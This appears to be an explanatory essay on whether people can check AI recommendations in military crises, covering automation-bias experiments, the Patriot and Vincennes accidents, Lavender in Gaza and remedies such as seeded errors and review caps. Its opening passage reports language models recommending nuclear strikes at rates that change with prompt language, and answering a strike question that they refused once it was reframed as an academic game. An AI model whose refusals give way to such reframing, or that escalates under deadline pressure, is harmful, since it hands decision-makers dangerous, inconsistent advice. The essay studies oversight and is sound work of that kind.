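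Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models as strategic advisers to a country that alone had nuclear weapons. Every model received the same history of nine rounds of escalation and recommended one action for the last round. Only the language of the prompt differed. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. American and Japanese headquarters could therefore receive different advice from the same model about the same crisis. Several models also refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but answered when the question was framed as a move in an academic game.

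These results show that a model that refuses a direct question may answer it when it is phrased differently, and that a model that shows restraint without a deadline may stop doing so when told that time is running out. Researchers cannot estimate from these results how likely AI advice is to turn a real crisis into a war. They could get closer by giving experienced officials the same crisis scenario, some with a model's advice and some without, and telling part of each group that they had an hour to decide and the rest that they had a day.

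## Can people check machine recommendations in the time they have?

A leader who gets a model's advice in a crisis and a duty officer who gets a ranked list of targets both need to recognise when the software is wrong. They may accept wrong recommendations because of automation bias, or reject correct ones because of *algorithm aversion*, which is unwarranted distrust of the software.

Automation bias can lead an officer to make an error of commission, such as approving a strike on a drilling rig because the classifier labelled it "launcher", or an error of omission, such as overlooking a real launcher because the classifier drew no box around it.

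General distrust of the software does not solve the problem. An officer who rejects a fifth of all recommendations at random stops a fifth of the mistaken strikes, but also a fifth of the justified ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore considers reliance appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

### Friend or foe in ten seconds

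Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they saw only part of the aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

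People with the least background in AI changed their minds after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overrate their understanding of it, and that learning more corrects this.

But switching can be reasonable. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, compared with 2.5 for guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. Participants also deferred to humans, and they switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was said to have had extensive testing and training. They switched slightly more in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of having less time.

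For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent. These figures are adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores.

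The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two cases.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, took part three years after the civilians, and started out much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against the civilians' 52 per cent. Adjusting for such differences only partly rules them out as explanations.

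They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower. Their 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). The count therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a cadet's correct answer and the cadet kept it, which does not show distrust.

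### When people cannot verify the advice

People deferred to advice far more in an experiment that gave them nothing to check it against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed 135 participants eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

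The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. These figures imply that they changed about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. They had some ability to tell when the robot was wrong, but not enough to offset the errors they made by following random advice.

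Participants could study the unmarked image for as long as they liked, but the evidence they needed was gone. The cadets had only seconds to make their first identification, but they could compare the aircraft with a guide. An officer may need only a few seconds to reject a wrong label if the picture clearly shows a bus. But if she can see only a score for whether a man belongs to an armed group, ten more minutes may not help unless she can open the calls and messages the score is based on.

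The largest experimental study with military participants points to the opposite conclusion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a replica of a targeting system. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information.

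The study is good evidence against the claim that soldiers always defer to software, but it does not show that they catch its mistakes. People can prefer human sources and still be unable to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. More detailed information helps only if it raises approval of right recommendations more than approval of wrong ones. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this is a single study with clear limitations. Participants also did not have to review hundreds of targets in a shift while a commander waited for the next one.

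Advice can change people's values as well as their view of the facts. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which here meant sacrificing the civilians, about half the cadets changed their answer. The robot and the human had almost the same effect.

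When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. Tossell and colleagues did not ask any cadets to reconsider without advice, so some may have switched only because the researchers kept asking. But the result casts doubt on the idea that software can supply the facts while people's judgement of what matters stays independent.

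A reviewer also needs to be willing to withhold judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports two studies in which 36 and 44 per cent of participants without access to AI declined to answer. Almost none declined when they could consult an AI tool. In a later study, participants won ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, but these incentives did not significantly increase the number who declined.

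With those payments, it is worth answering whenever a participant is more than 50 per cent sure. An officer who needs to be 95 per cent sure before she strikes has much more reason to say "I don't know", but she can't do so on a screen that offers only "approve" and "reject".

### The Patriot shootdowns and the USS Vincennes

Accidents show that people can go wrong by trusting a machine and by misreading one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Patriot does more than support decisions because it can fire automatically, but crews were supposed to supervise it.

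The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They checked for the electronic reply that identifies friendly aircraft and got none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. In the second case, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to later accounts, a commander ordered the launchers made ready, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired.

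On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew decided it was an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded data consistent with an airliner, including a steady climb, but the crew had to interpret them. Kahn and colleagues overstate this when they write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner.

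| | Machine's error | Crew's error | Error in how they were joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Mistook an aircraft for a missile | Accepted the classification and fired | Broad criteria for classifying missiles, little training in spotting false alarms, poor links to other units |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Reported a missile that did not exist | Made the launchers ready | Readying the launchers in automatic mode let the system fire |
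| Airbus, 1988 | No major fault in the recorded data | Reported a descent when the aircraft was climbing, and linked it to a military transponder signal from elsewhere | Displays showed altitude as a number without its trend, and an operator had to move the transponder search area by hand |

Horowitz and Kahn describe the Patriot accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of relying on automatic settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That training suited a heavy missile attack but not skies full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very low misclassification rate was likely to produce some false alarms.

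Telling crews to distrust machines might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the Airbus, because the cruiser's own consoles showed the correct altitude. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat. His judgment did not stop the attack because nobody had arranged for his ship to check the cruiser's identification before the cruiser fired.

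### Lavender and Habsora in Gaza

The most disputed case of rapid review is Israel's campaign in Gaza after October 2023. Israeli forces reportedly used Habsora ("the Gospel") to propose targets and Lavender to estimate which people belonged to armed groups. Lavender scored every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a Hamas militant, according to Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine summarising +972 Magazine's investigation. Another program, Where's Daddy, alerted soldiers when a suspect returned home.

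Arab News reports that analysts using these systems went from producing roughly 50 targets in a year to a peak of 100 in a day. A reader's comment on the blog post *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare*, which states that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks and repeats the reports of reviews as short as 20 seconds.

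The Israeli military rejected those reports. An article in Justice, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, describes the military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues also consider the early reports of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect", citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement.

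Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without logs showing when each officer opened and closed a file, but both accounts could be partly true. An army can require independent checks that officers skip under pressure, or commanders can decide in advance that a certain score is good enough, which leaves officers little to decide. Kahn and colleagues distinguish the second problem from automation bias because the officers are following a procedure that relies too heavily on the software. This may also explain why Israeli personnel were wary of software in an experiment while others reportedly approved its suggestions within seconds in Gaza.

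The length of review was partly a choice about staff and pace, since the number of targets did not by itself require such short reviews. Reviewing 37,000 targets for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in about 23 days. For longer reviews, the army would have needed enough trained analysts and had to accept a slower start.

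Checking a target's identity carefully would not settle how many civilians a strike may kill. The Israeli human rights group Breaking the Silence, drawing on soldiers' testimony, put the number at about 15 for one low-level Hamas member, according to NZ Herald. Software also helped estimate how many civilians were present, using drone footage and mobile phone signals. An officer might therefore have to check one program's identification of a man and another's estimate of how many people were around him. The Israeli military says its assessments of collateral damage follow the law of armed conflict.

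### How much time, and how many mistakes

Critics cite 86 seconds per decision for the war with Iran, which would be the review time only if a single team handled a day's 1,000 targets one after another. If *k* teams work in parallel around the clock, each target gets 86,400*k*/1,000 seconds. Twenty teams would have about 29 minutes per target, although covering the day in eight-hour shifts would take sixty teams. If staffs had already reviewed 600 of the targets before the war, the twenty teams would have 72 minutes for each of the other 400. A launcher that may leave within minutes still has to be reviewed quickly, however many teams are available.

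More time is useful only if it helps reviewers find mistakes. Let *N* be the number of nominated targets, *p* the share that are correct and *d* the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch. The number of wrong approvals is then

*N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

If a system makes *N* = 1,000 nominations and a fraction *p* = 0.9 are correct, 100 are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the wrong ones (*d* = 0.5), 50 get through. If they catch a tenth (*d* = 0.1), 90 get through. The values of *p* and *d* are illustrative and do not describe any real targeting system.

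Civilian experiments give a rough idea of *d*. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 35 per cent of the AI's incorrect recommendations. Tutors in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave the right answer 34 per cent of the time when the AI's label was wrong. The robot experiment by Holbrook and colleagues also implies about 34 per cent, if cases in which the robot agreed with a participant's mistake are included. At that rate, about 66 of the 100 wrong nominations would get through. The tasks were so different that the similar results are probably a coincidence, and trained staffs with time and access to the evidence could do much better.

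Participants in the 2022 experiment also rejected about 18 per cent of correct recommendations. At that rate, reviewers in the example would stop 166 right strikes along with 35 wrong ones. A commander might accept that for targets in a crowded city, but not for launchers about to fire at a city.

Better software can make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.95 would halve the number of wrong nominations the software makes. But if reviewers relaxed so much that *d* fell from 0.5 to 0.1, 45 wrong nominations would get through, compared with 50 before, and civilians would hardly be safer.

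The formula leaves out the "triage trap", in which software removes options before the commander sees them. A War on the Rocks article treats this as separate from automation bias, and reviewers would not solve it even with *d* = 1.

### Evidence for the remedies

Training is the usual recommendation. The cadets' results are encouraging, but West Point selects its students, so the results could partly reflect their abilities rather than its teaching. Experience in a subject seems to help somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 75.5 per cent for other participants. The content of training also matters. The Patriot crews' training had encouraged them to trust the system. An army could test a course by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its analysts and comparing how many planted errors each half caught.

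Showing uncertainty or explanations has had mixed results. The cadets responded sensibly to information about an adviser's testing, while the civilians largely ignored it. In the 2022 experiment, participants who also saw predicted outcomes overrode 29 per cent of incorrect recommendations, compared with an average of 35 per cent across all versions. The extra information made them more willing to accept the AI's advice, including when it was wrong. Users may like an explanation that makes them less careful, so designers should measure how each display affects errors.

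The order in which people receive information may matter too. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes an experiment in which airline pilots chose where to divert a flight. Pilots who saw a recommended airport were six times as likely to choose it without considering the traffic there, but the study was so small that the true ratio could be from about 0.9 to 39. A headquarters could show analysts the evidence first and the software's label only after they have recorded their own view. That would not be enough by itself, since Holbrook's participants also answered first and still deferred to the robot.

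A headquarters could also mix seeded errors, which are recommendations the organisers know to be wrong, into the reviewers' work. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Seeded errors should help because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In laboratory experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Wrong recommendations would also become rare as software improved, and seeded errors would mean that reviewers saw them more often.

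Seeding would also let a force measure *d* for its own staff. Adding ten seeded errors to every 1,000 daily recommendations would increase the workload by 1 per cent and produce 100 test cases in ten days. If reviewers caught 50, the force would know that *d* was roughly between 0.4 and 0.6 for errors of that kind. The organisers would have to ensure that no seeded target could reach a weapon. They would also need to include old records and mistaken identities as well as obvious mislabelled images, or reviewers would learn to catch only the easy errors. No published experiment has shown how well this works in military targeting.

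Adding a second reviewer can catch more errors, but it can also reject more correct nominations. If a strike needs approval from two reviewers who each independently catch half the errors, only 25 of the 100 wrong nominations get through, compared with 50 with one reviewer. But if each also rejects a tenth of the 900 correct ones, the force loses 171 of them, compared with 90 with one reviewer. The second review adds almost nothing if the reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the target and therefore catches only a tenth of the remaining 50 errors, because 45 still get through.

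Experiments suggest that more advice does not always help people judge an AI's recommendations. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), second opinions from other people made participants rely less on an AI, whether it was right or wrong. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tended to follow a panel of three AIs when its members agreed, even when they were wrong. When the panel disagreed, participants relied on it less, but their decisions were not necessarily more accurate. A second reviewer, whether a person or a program, is most useful when it has different evidence and has not seen the first reviewer's answer.

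A command can deal directly with the shortage of time by capping the number of targets it approves each day. If it wants two hours of review for each planned target and has twenty teams working around the clock, it should approve no more than 240 a day. It could exempt launchers and other urgent targets, and require a senior officer to record the reason each time. The experiments above support such a cap only indirectly, because none of them gave military staffs different amounts of time for the same targets. Researchers could test the effect of review time cheaply by giving similar teams two, ten or thirty minutes for each case and counting the errors they caught.

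Shereshevsky gives another reason for a limit, which would apply even if reviewers caught every mistake. The law permits but does not require armed forces to attack lawful targets, and in the past they have left many alone, partly because they could not find or process them all. He contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. He and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem suggest presuming AI-assisted strikes illegal when expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such harm only for high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that high value is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by placing more forces among civilians.
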